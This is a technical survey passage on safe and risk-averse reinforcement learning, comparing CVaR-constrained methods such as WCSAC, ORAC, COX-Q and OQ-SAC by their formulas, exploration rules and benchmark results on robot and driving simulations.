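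$A_C$ is the extra cost of an action compared with what π would incur on average in that state. The ratio corrects for data collected by older policies. If an older policy chose an action with probability 0.4 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.2, that sample gets half the weight. A similar formula predicts the mean squared cost return, and the two predictions together give a variance, which is then used to compute a Gaussian CVaR.

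This CVaR is computed over whole episodes, so differences between starting layouts add to the variance, unlike in WCSAC. It is still discounted, so in principle accidents late in an episode count for little. It also has the same errors from assuming a Gaussian distribution. Kim and Oh use α = 0.125 because, for a Gaussian, keeping the CVaR at that level within the limit ensures that at most 5% of outcomes exceed the limit. The 90/10 policy has a Gaussian CVaR of about 59 at this α, so it would pass a limit of 60 even though 10% of its episodes have a cost of 100.

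The ratio corrects how often each action occurs but not how often the robot visits each state. Kim and Oh bound the resulting error by a constant times the product of two distances, the candidate policy's distance from the old policies and its distance from the current one. If optimisation were exact, costs were Gaussian and this bound were added as a margin, every update would be safe. But at γ = 0.99, if one action can change the expected cost by 1 and the two distances are 0.1 and 0.01, the margin is at least 40, while the discounted limit is 2.5. Kim and Oh leave the margin out because it would make the updates too small.

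The printed proof also has a gap. One step replaces the sum of two standard deviations in a denominator with the CVaR, which makes the fraction smaller whenever the CVaR exceeds that sum. For example, with a mean of 10 and standard deviations of 1, the sum is 2 and the CVaR is 11.6.

In practice, the restriction on step size remains. The trust region has size δ = 0.001 when the current policy matches the data in the buffer, and it shrinks as the two diverge. Under Kim and Oh's formula, the permitted step falls to 38% of δ when the divergence equals δ, and to 8% when it is ten times δ. The buffer also holds only 50,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the task, compared with a million for Safe Langevin.

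Kim and Oh tested the off-policy method with five seeds on two locomotion tasks, three modified Safety Gym tasks and a wheeled robot called Jackal. Their score is the return divided by one plus the number of violations, so one violation halves it. The off-policy method scored higher than TRC, WCSAC and Constrained Policy Optimization on every task. In ten real-world episodes, Jackal had no violations with either TRC or the off-policy method. They did not test WCSAC on the real robot because its policy kept the robot at the starting position in simulation.

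Most of the gain came from sources other than risk aversion. The same method at α = 1 had similar scores overall and a higher one on HalfCheetah, although α = 0.125 led to fewer violations during training on three of the five simulated benchmark tasks. Violations rose when Kim and Oh treated stored data as if the current policy had collected it. On the Point robot's task, raising the batch for each update from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut violations over training from about 85,000 to 28,000, while the return fell from 17.1 to 14.6.

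### Trust regions combined with entropy and several limits

SafeTAC brings back the entropy bonus but uses Tsallis entropy instead of ordinary entropy, which encourages random actions even near a hazard. Tsallis entropy has a parameter $q$ and equals ordinary entropy at $q = 1$. For larger $q$, the ideal policy can give the worst actions zero probability. The network can only approximate this because its policy is a mixture of Gaussians, whose density is never zero.

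Kim and colleagues used SafeTAC to test the update rule directly. On the Point robot's task, they replaced the trust region with a multiplier and kept everything else the same. The score fell from 10.11 to −0.15, meaning the robot made no progress on the task, while violations over training stayed at about 118,000. This failure can't be attributed to multipliers in general, because SAC-Lagrangian, which also uses a multiplier, has earned returns of 15 to 23 on similar tasks in other groups' experiments.

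The critic mattered as much as the update rule. SafeTAC trains its cost critics on targets that combine observed costs over many steps. With one-step targets, the score fell to −0.02 and the final violation rate tripled. A trust region does not protect against a biased critic, because the predicted CVaR in each subproblem comes from that critic.

On the real Jackal robot, SafeTAC earned a return of 21.4 and TRC 10.2, and neither had a collision in ten episodes. WCSAC had no violations, but its return was only 1.9, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an overly large multiplier.

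*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extends the approach to robots that must meet several constraints at once, such as keeping their balance and saving energy. A new policy may violate all of them, and the trust region may contain no safe policy. Reducing one violation at a time can be slow, so the method solves a quadratic program for the smallest policy change that, to a linear approximation, reduces every violated cost and keeps the others within their limits.

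A policy updated this way provably meets all its limits after finitely many steps. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that the steps are small enough, and that each constraint is a smooth, convex function of the policy's parameters. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the convexity assumption. In experiments on locomotion tasks with several constraints, the method needed about half as many steps to meet all limits as the next best method. Its critics learn quantiles, but the constraint is still the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it can miss rare, large costs, as the Gaussian formula does.

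### Optimizing the threshold along with the policy

Lee and colleagues, who limit optimized certainty equivalents such as CVaR, keep the multiplier but do without a distributional critic. Instead, they adjust the threshold $t$ from the minimisation formula during training. If $v$ is the quantity to limit at each step, such as speed, the method trains a standard algorithm on the modified reward

$$r - \lambda\left(t + \frac{(v - t)_+}{\alpha}\right).$$

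The method then collects episodes with the resulting policy, takes one gradient step on λ and one on $t$, and trains again. If $t$ converges correctly, it marks where the worst fraction α of steps begins. In the running tasks, $t$ ended up close to that quantile of the observed speeds.

Searching over λ may not find the best policy within the limit. A multiplier method replaces "find the best policy within the limit" with "find the λ for which the best penalised policy has the lowest value". In general, the second problem can have a better value than the first, and its policy may break the limit. When the two values are equal, the problem has strong duality. Lee and colleagues prove strong duality for any fixed $t$ for which some policy meets the limits with some margin. Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Paternain and colleagues for constraints on averages.

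The result extends to the best $t$ if such a policy exists for every threshold in an interval around that $t$. Nobody knows this interval in advance, so the algorithm searches a wider range and may find only an approximate solution. It is an open question whether strong duality holds without the condition.

Some of this still holds when the policy is a neural network. If a network can approximate every policy to within ε, the gap between the two problems is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ at γ = 0.99. Lee and colleagues also prove that the updates of $t$ and λ approach a stationary point, provided that the inner algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy every time. With noisy gradients, halving the permitted error can multiply their bound on the number of updates by 256, and each update includes a round of policy training. The stationary point may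 also be only a local solution.

The experiments used PPO, which is on-policy, and trained for 5 to 18 million steps. On four navigation tasks, the final policies had a mean cost of zero over their last ten episodes. Their returns, with those of PPO without a limit in parentheses, were 2.6 (24.3) on Button, 39.2 (60.2) on Circle, 13.6 (21.9) on Goal and 2.4 (0.9) on Push. The return on Button was therefore about 89% lower with the limit. Ten episodes also provide little evidence about the tail, because a policy that has an accident in one episode out of ten on average would have a 35% chance of completing all ten without an accident.

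An off-policy learner could replace PPO in this scheme. The modified reward depends only on $r$, $v$, $t$ and λ, so the algorithm could recompute it for every stored transition whenever $t$ or λ changed. Lee and colleagues did not test this. The limit would still apply to the worst steps instead of the worst episodes.

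## Exploration when the agent is risk-averse

WCSAC collects its own training data, so if it underestimates an action's cost, it can correct the estimate by trying the action and incurring the cost. An overestimate can stay wrong for the rest of training, because the agent avoids the action. A tail penalty makes this worse because the tail estimate for a rarely tried action rests on very little data.

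### The guarded maze

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal. A guard sometimes demands a payment on the short path, but never on the long one. McCarthy and colleagues made the payment a cost separate from the reward. In their version, the agent loses 1 point of reward per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal. The short path has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it, the long path always has a cost of 4, and the cost limit is 5.

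If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, which is within the limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. A risk-neutral agent should therefore take the short path, and an agent with a CVaR limit at that level should take the long one. McCarthy and colleagues trained each method ten times for 500,000 steps. ORAC is their own method, described below.

| Guard probability | Method | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps needed |
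|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | – |
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | – |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in every run, as expected. When WCSAC failed, it took neither path and never reached the goal.

The step counts make WCSAC look slower than it was, because they include each failed run as 500,000 steps. In its successful runs, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps at a guard probability of 15%, fewer than ORAC. At 10%, it needed 250,000, while ORAC needed about 204,000. ORAC's clear advantage is that it got stuck less often.

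McCarthy and colleagues infer that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path. A rough calculation shows how large the error would have to be. Suppose the short path takes 12 steps and the long path 25, so their returns are 4 and −9, while an agent that never reaches the goal gets −32 at no cost. With correct costs, the long path is best when λ is between about 0.8 and 5.75. But if the critic estimates the long path's cost at more than about 12.8, the long path is never the best choice, and the agent takes the short path when λ is low and stays away from the goal when λ is high.

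An accurate critic can also steer the agent away from the long path, because it predicts the cost of taking one action and then following the current policy. If that policy usually leads the agent towards the guard, even a first step towards the long path has a tail cost of 20.

In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze without exploring the long path, so McCarthy and colleagues added a reward of 1 there. Even with this hint, WCSAC failed in more than half of its 20 runs.

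### When the worst episodes all look the same

Greenberg and colleagues describe another way risk aversion can stop learning, which they call blindness to success. It affects methods that apply CVaR to the reward and learn only from the worst fraction α of each batch of episodes. Early in training on their maze, about 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard, so they all had the same low return, and the worst 5% contained only these episodes. A small change to the policy could not raise their average, and the few successful episodes had no effect on the update.

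They prove that such an agent is unlikely to escape. Let $b$ be the share of episodes tied at the lowest return, with $b > \alpha$, and let $N$ be the number of episodes in a batch. The probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}.$$

For $b = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and batches of 400, this probability is less than one in ten million, even over a million updates. To address this, they start training at $\alpha = 1$ and lower $\alpha$ gradually. They also sample difficult conditions, such as episodes with a guard, more often, which requires some control over the training environment.

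WCSAC avoids this problem because its reward critics learn from all the stored data and CVaR applies only to the cost. But it still fails in the guarded maze, even though McCarthy and colleagues started λ at 0 there, which left almost no penalty on cost early in training.

### Optimism with a separate exploring policy

Ordinary soft actor-critic has a related problem. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, point out that the actor follows the lower of two reward predictions, so it can settle on an action that looks best only because the critics underestimate the alternatives. Its Gaussian policy also tries actions on both sides of the mean equally often, although past policies have usually explored one side already. They therefore collect data with a second policy, which has the same spread as the policy being trained (the target policy)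 but a mean shifted towards actions that might be better than the critics predict.

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) extends this method to a limit on tail cost. It trains two reward critics and several quantile cost critics, and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much they disagree. Let $\bar Q_r$ and $\sigma_r$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward predictions, and $\bar C_u$ and $\sigma_u$ those of the predictions for cost quantile $u$. ORAC computes an upper bound for reward and a lower bound for each cost quantile:

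$$\hat Q_r = \bar Q_r + w_r\sigma_r, \qquad \hat C_u = \bar C_u - w_c\sigma_u.$$

The weights $w_r$ and $w_c$ set the degree of optimism. Averaging $\hat C_u$ over the top fraction α of quantiles gives an optimistic CVaR, $\hat\Gamma$. The agent is therefore optimistic when its estimates are uncertain, but still averse to randomness in the environment.

ORAC also adjusts the safety multiplier for exploration:

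$$\hat\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \hat\Gamma - d\big).$$

The weight on cost is lower when the optimistic CVaR is below the limit and higher when it is above. This adjustment adds a quantity in units of cost to a multiplier that converts cost into reward, so rescaling cost, for example by counting each violation as 10 instead of 1, would change how the agent explores.

Finally, ORAC moves the mean action from $\mu_T$ in the target policy to $\mu_E$ in the exploring policy:

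$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma g}}, \qquad g = \nabla_a\big[\hat Q_r - \hat\lambda\,\hat\Gamma\big]_{a=\mu_T}.$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance of the target policy. The gradient $g$ sets only the direction of the shift, and δ sets its size. For a single action variable, the mean moves by δ standard deviations.

Suppose a robot has one steering command $a$, with a current mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Near $a = 0$, the reward critics predict $6 + 3a$ and $4 + a$, and two cost critics predict tail costs of $8 + 5a$ and $4 + a$. With $w_r = 3$ and $w_c = 2$, the bounds are

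$$\hat Q_r = (5 + 2a) + 3(1 + a) = 8 + 5a, \qquad \hat\Gamma = (6 + 3a) - 2(2 + 2a) = 2 - a.$$

If the limit is 5 and λ is 4, then $\hat\lambda = 4 + 2 - 5 = 1$ and $g = 5 + 1 = 6$. With δ = 4, the exploring policy has a mean of 0.8. An actor that used the lower reward prediction and the average tail cost would have a gradient of $1 - 4 \times 3 = -11$ and would move in the opposite direction. The exploring policy tries the action on which the critics disagree most. If the action turns out to have a low cost, the critics' cost estimates fall and the target policy can follow, but the robot incurs the cost even if it turns out to be high.

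McCarthy and colleagues start δ at 4 and reduce it linearly to 0 over training. They describe δ as a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, but a shift of four standard deviations gives a divergence of 8. Ciosek and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\delta}$ in place of δ in their formula, which would give a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations and a divergence of exactly 4.

ORAC can explore only where its critics' estimates differ. If all the critics overestimate an action's cost by the same amount, the lower bound is too high by that amount, as is the average.

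### ORAC beyond the maze

The main tests used modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400 steps per episode and an undiscounted cost limit of 10. McCarthy and colleagues trained each method on ten seeds for 5 million steps, then tested each policy for 100 episodes. Each cell gives the mean return, the mean cost, and the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.5 and α = 0.25. WCSAC and ORAC each had five cost critics.

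| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 / 15.5 / 25.4 / 31.0 | 14.6 / 19.7 / 29.4 / 36.1 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 / 5.0 / 8.7 / 11.9 | 14.2 / 6.7 / 11.9 / 16.5 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 / 4.9 / 8.9 / 12.4 | 13.9 / 5.4 / 9.6 / 13.2 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 / 3.9 / 7.2 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 8.3 / 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 / 3.9 / 7.2 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 8.7 / 12.7 |

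ORAC met the limit at its own risk level in three of four cases, and WCSAC did so in one, but the differences are small. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's return on PointButton1 at α = 0.25 significantly higher, but the figures are 11.2 ± 3.1 and 10.1 ± 3.7. If these uncertainties are standard deviations across seeds, this gap could easily be due to chance.

Changing how WCSAC calculates CVaR mattered more than exploration. For these tasks, McCarthy and colleagues replaced the average of the top quantiles with the minimisation formula for CVaR, and searched for its threshold during training. In a comparison with five seeds, this cut WCSAC's CVaR at α = 0.5 from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1 and from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1. ORAC's exploration lowered it by another 2.3 on PointButton1 but did not lower it on PointGoal1.

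The results also depend on ORAC's settings. McCarthy and colleagues tried eight combinations of $w_r$, $w_c$ and the number of cost critics on PointButton1 at α = 0.5, most with four seeds. Only two combinations kept CVaR within the limit. CVaR was 9.9 with two critics, 14.6 with three, 9.6 with five and 14.1 with eight, which suggests a lot of noise. Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC and found that it could reach safe policies on locomotion tasks without the optimistic shift.

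The gain in return was clearer in CityLearn, a simulation of energy use in buildings. The agent is rewarded for reducing demand on the grid and incurs a cost when it fails to keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts. Each episode represents a month and has 720 steps, with a cost limit of 720. With α = 0.05 and ten seeds, ORAC had a return of −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418, and both kept CVaR at about 700. SAC-Lagrangian's return was far higher, at −606, but its mean cost of 773 exceeded the limit. ORAC closed about 15% of the gap in return between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian.

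None of these results measures the harm done while exploring. The paper's training curves come from test runs of the target policy, so they leave out the exploring policy's costs. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like WCSAC, aims for safety at deployment and doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

### Exploring within the cost limit

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to control that harm in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Their method, Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q), also shifts the mean of the exploring policy, but adjusts the direction and length of the shift to limit cost.

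Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the optimistic reward and $g_c$ the gradient of the optimistic cost. If the predicted mean cost is within the limit, the agent follows $g_r$ alone (although the paper's pseudocode keeps the cost term). If it is above the limit, a natural direction is $g_r - \lambda g_c$, but this can raise the cost when $g_r$ is large or lower the reward when λ is large. COX-Q therefore picks the closest direction $g^*$ that, according to the critics, does neither:

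$$g_r^\top \Sigma\, g^* \ge 0, \qquad g_c^\top \Sigma\, g^* \le 0.$$

Suppose an agent controls a car's acceleration and steering, with equal variance in both, and $g_r = (2, 1)$ and $g_c = (1, 0)$. At λ = 1, the combined gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the car would accelerate and raise its cost. COX-Q removes the part along $g_c$, leaving $(0, 1)$, which changes only the steering. At λ = 3, the combined gradient is $(-1, 1)$, which would lower both cost and reward. The corrected direction is $(-0.6, 1.2)$, which still lowers the cost but leaves the reward unchanged. These results hold only for small shifts because they use gradients at the current mean action.

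COX-Q also shortens the shift if the full length would push the predicted mean cost over the limit. With a limit of 2.5 and a predicted cost of 2.0, it halves a shift expected to add 1.0. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and the shift would raise it further, COX-Q sets the length to zero.

A further rule adjusts the maximum shift δ according to the average cost of recent data, and is meant to reduce exploration when cost is high. However, the printed rule chooses δ to minimise $\delta(d - \bar c)$, where $d$ is the cost limit and $\bar c$ is the recent average cost. This makes δ smaller when cost is below the limit and larger when it is above, the reverse of what Li and colleagues describe. The training costs in their experiments suggest that the code works as intended.

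### Truncated cost critics

All these controls depend on the cost critic. Li and colleagues expect the critic to underestimate cost, because the actor favours actions whose cost is underestimated. To counter this, they adapt a method for rewards from *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020). The original method pools the quantiles from several critics, sorts them and discards the highest, which lowers an inflated reward estimate. COX-Q does the same for reward, but discards the lowest quantiles for cost.

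If two cost critics predict the quantiles 0, 0, 1, 3, 8 and 0, 1, 2, 4, 11, the pooled average is 3. Dropping the two lowest values raises it to 3.75. This is the CVaR of the pooled distribution at α = 0.8, although the truncation is meant to correct an error, not to express risk aversion. When the truncated pool serves as the target for the critics, the increase can build up from one state to the next, as it does with nested CVaR. Too much truncation can therefore make an agent very cautious. Li and colleagues did not truncate in navigation, where they expected truncation to suppress learning, and truncated only the reward critics in driving.

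### Velocity and navigation results

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with on-policy methods and four off-policy ones: quantile WCSAC, ORAC, SAC-Lagrangian with a conservative cost estimate, and CAL, which also estimates cost conservatively and adds a stronger penalty for violations. ORAC's code was not public, so they wrote their own version. They changed its critics for the velocity and driving tasks because they couldn't find stable settings for the original.

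With ten seeds on four speed-limited robots, COX-Q earned high returns, had almost no safety cost in tests and kept its training cost near or below the limit. The main text gives this limit as 5 per episode, but the appendix gives it as 25. Each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. With the same truncated critics, ORAC-style exploration raised the training cost, while COX-Q's controls kept it within the limit.

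The exploration rule made little difference on the five navigation tasks, which had a limit of 10. COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods, with the largest gains on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. However, a version with the same critics but no optimistic exploration did about as well. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so COX-Q's correction seldom applied.

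Early in training on these tasks, the critics underestimated cost and the policies broke the limit. McCarthy and colleagues blame the opposite error in the guarded maze. Lowering a cost estimate that is already too low can only make exploration more dangerous. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost is the main obstacle in tasks where costs are rare, and that exploration matters less.

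### Accidents in simulated driving

In the driving experiment, Li and colleagues counted accidents during both training and testing. A simulated car had to overtake on a highway, cross an intersection or turn at a T-junction, and each crash or serious violation incurred a cost of 10. They trained each method once per scenario for 512,000 steps, then tested it on 2,000 episodes. Each cell lists three counts in order: test episodes that ended in a collision, off-road driving or a rule violation; test episodes that ran out of time; and collisions and off-road events during training.

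| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy (CPPOPID) | 430 / 0 / 3,697 | 214 / 0 / 4,969 | 289 / 0 / 5,513 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 196 / 2 / 1,570 | 53 / 0 / 1,755 | 81 / 0 / 1,965 |
| CAL | 193 / 1 / 1,544 | 24 / 1 / 739 | 36 / 17 / 1,675 |
| ORAC, truncated critics | 100 / 887 / 3,215 | 19 / 12 / 3,589 | 33 / 86 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 103 / 0 / 1,665 | 14 / 0 / 1,123 | 21 / 5 / 1,794 |

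ORAC and COX-Q had the same kind of critics here, so the comparison mainly reflects how they explored. ORAC had 2.3 times as many accidents in training as COX-Q, and its final policy was no safer. In the overtaking scenario, the policy also ran out of time in 44% of test episodes, so optimistic exploration doesn't necessarily prevent an overcautious final policy. With only one training run per method and scenario, some of these differences could be chance.

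No method met the nominal cost limit of 0.01 per episode. Even COX-Q at the intersection had 14 failures in 2,000 episodes, which gives an average cost of 0.07. Li and colleagues chose this low limit so that the agent would stay above it and often have to resolve conflicts between reward and cost. They also switched off the rule that adjusts the maximum shift, because it would have reduced exploration to nothing.

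### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, take the opposite approach to unfamiliar actions. Their critic $F(s,a)$ predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a fall, and they train it to overestimate. With $y$ as the usual target and $w$ as a weight, its loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(F(s,a) - y)^2\big] + w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[F(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[F(s,a)]\Big).$$

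The second term lowers the predicted risk of actions in the stored data and raises it for actions that the current policy would choose. The two effects cancel if the policy would choose the same actions as those in the data. If the policy moves towards actions that are not in the data, their predicted risk goes up.

Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it if $F$ is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the permitted failure rate and the recent one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with a permitted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, it is only 0.0002. If recent failures exceed the permitted rate, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the agent always takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

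Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit each change to the policy and prove a bound on the policy's failure probability after every update. The bound is loose when γ is close to 1 because it contains the term $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where δ is the largest permitted change in the policy and $\epsilon$ is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on failure risk in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this term is about $443\epsilon$. The bound is therefore of little use unless $\epsilon$ is tiny or the critic's overestimate is large enough to offset the term.

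In tests with four seeds on five simulated tasks, in which robots avoided traps, pushed blocks or walked, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. A stricter failure limit slowed learning. Failures still occurred when the permitted rate was zero, mostly early in training when the critic was inaccurate.

This kind of caution would probably make the guarded maze harder. An agent that rarely takes the long path has little data about it, so a conservative critic would raise the path's predicted risk further. In *COP-Q*, Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) try to stay cautious about cost without being equally cautious about reward. Their method measures how the critics' errors in reward and cost are correlated. If critics that predict a higher cost for an action also tend to predict a higher reward, then assuming the higher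 cost is a reason to expect more reward, so the method keeps its pessimistic cost estimate but makes the reward estimate less pessimistic.

### Harm in training and harm afterwards

Training can be very unsafe even when the final policy is safe. Even an agent that averages a cost of exactly 10 per 400-step episode accumulates a total cost of 125,000 over 5 million steps. In a simulator, unsafe behavior wastes only computing time, so optimistic exploration makes sense if it leads to a better policy. On a real robot, the same exploration can damage the machine or hurt someone.

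Over the three driving scenarios, COX-Q had 4,582 accidents in training and CAL had 3,958, but in the 6,000 test episodes COX-Q failed 138 times and CAL 253 times. If accidents in training and deployment are equally bad, COX-Q's 624 extra training accidents are worth accepting only if the car then drives more than roughly 33,000 episodes. A developer who trains in simulation can ignore this threshold if the policy works as well on the road.

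Both optimistic and conservative methods remain weakest early in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q cannot control cost while its critics are inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that an agent must fail a few times if it learns about failure only from experience. Reducing those first failures requires knowledge from another source. In their walking task, for example, Bharadhwaj and colleagues started the comparison methods from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

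## What comparisons across tasks show about safety and return

Most comparisons of constrained methods report mean cost. Ji and colleagues, for example, list only mean return and mean cost in their benchmark tables for Safety-Gymnasium. The few papers that report tail results mostly use the worst half or quarter of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming used the same test to measure CVaR at α = 0.1 for a wide range of methods.

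Each trained policy ran for 100 test episodes, always taking its mean action. Its score is the average of its ten highest undiscounted episode costs, and it is tail-safe if that average is at most 25, the usual limit. All policies used the same 100 random seeds, so no method could score better because it got easier layouts.

### Tails of methods that limit the mean

The first test used three navigation tasks to compare five methods that limit expected cost. Only SAC-Lagrangian is off-policy. TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are on-policy and restrict how far each update can change the policy.

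| Method | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
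| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, but only CPO on PointGoal1 fits the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. In the other eight rows the mean cost is also far above the limit of 25, so these methods failed to meet even the easier mean limit they were designed for. The table shows how bad the worst episodes get, but it gives little evidence about whether a policy that met a mean limit would have a bad tail.

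### Stricter constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the tail with four kinds of stricter constraint. They collected 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, each with a different configuration and one seed.

- *Feasibility gating* (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. Its target is the larger of the current violation and the discounted prediction for the next state, so one unsafe step counts as much as fifty. In one version, the policy pursues reward only where the critic predicts safety.
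- *Budget as state* (4 runs) gives the policy the remaining cost budget as an input, as in Sauté RL.
- *A tail-driven multiplier* (12 runs) keeps the ordinary cost critic of SAC-Lagrangian but adjusts λ using the costs of the last ten training episodes.
- *A quantile cost critic* (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles and penalises the highest ones, while λ follows the observed tail. This is the closest of the four to the second WCSAC.

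Of the 17 PointGoal1 policies tested with the full 100 episodes, including one trained without a constraint, none was tail-safe. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two kinds were tried, the return stayed near zero and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

Estimating CVaR from only ten episodes may have hurt the methods that adjust λ from recent episodes. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so the estimate is just the highest of the ten costs. For the 90/10 policy, this estimate is 100 about 65% of the time and 0 otherwise, which makes it noisy and too low on average. Using a longer list of recent costs would have made the estimate steadier.

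A conflict between reward and safety can explain why a safe policy earns little reward, but these policies earned none and were still unsafe. A robot that never moved would also earn no reward, but on a map with fixed hazards it would incur no cost unless it started inside one. Training can readily produce such a policy, since Kim and Oh reported that WCSAC kept their simulated Jackal robot at its starting position.

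The recorded episodes suggest that the robots got stuck. In the highest-cost navigation episodes of one later set of policies, cost accumulated over much of the episode. Testing with the mean action may have made this worse, because it removes the random motion that could carry a stalled robot out of a hazard.

### OQ-SAC on eight tasks

Tetteh and Fleming next built OQ-SAC, short for optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC, by adapting ORAC. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. The actor's loss is

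$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) - \bar Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,\bar\Gamma(s,a)\big],$$

where $\bar Q_r$ is the average reward prediction and $\bar\Gamma$ is the average of the top four cost quantiles, over all three critics. Four out of 16 means that training uses α = 0.25, although the test uses 0.1.

As in ORAC, the robot explores by shifting its action optimistically, but the shift is very small. The shift has a total length of 0.03, where each motor command ranges from −1 to 1, while ORAC starts with a shift of four standard deviations.

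OQ-SAC also samples stored data differently from ORAC, drawing a quarter of each critic batch from the 10% of transitions with the highest immediate cost. If an action leads to a costly outcome 10% of the time, and those outcomes make up that top 10%, they fill about 33% of the batch. Unless the loss corrects for this oversampling, the critics will overestimate the risk of any action whose immediate cost is uncertain.

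Tetteh and Fleming set the safety multiplier by hand for each task and keep it fixed, so the limit of 25 does not directly affect training. They chose a fixed multiplier after an adaptive one performed poorly in one run on Ant. In that run, the logged return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy scored −628 when tested with its mean action.

Each cell of the next table gives the mean return, the mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.1. All methods trained for a million steps with three seeds, except OQ-SAC, which trained for 500,000 steps on HalfCheetah and used five seeds on Walker2d.

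| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 | 3,146 / 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 | 517 / 7.5 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 171 / 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 | 551 / 52 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 5.5 / 90 / 297 |
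| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 7.0 / 71 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 | 4.0 / 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | 0.6 / 49 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. In Walker2d, four of its five policies were tail-safe and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on every seed in Ant and Walker2d, and had a higher return than OQ-SAC in Ant. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe policy in every task.

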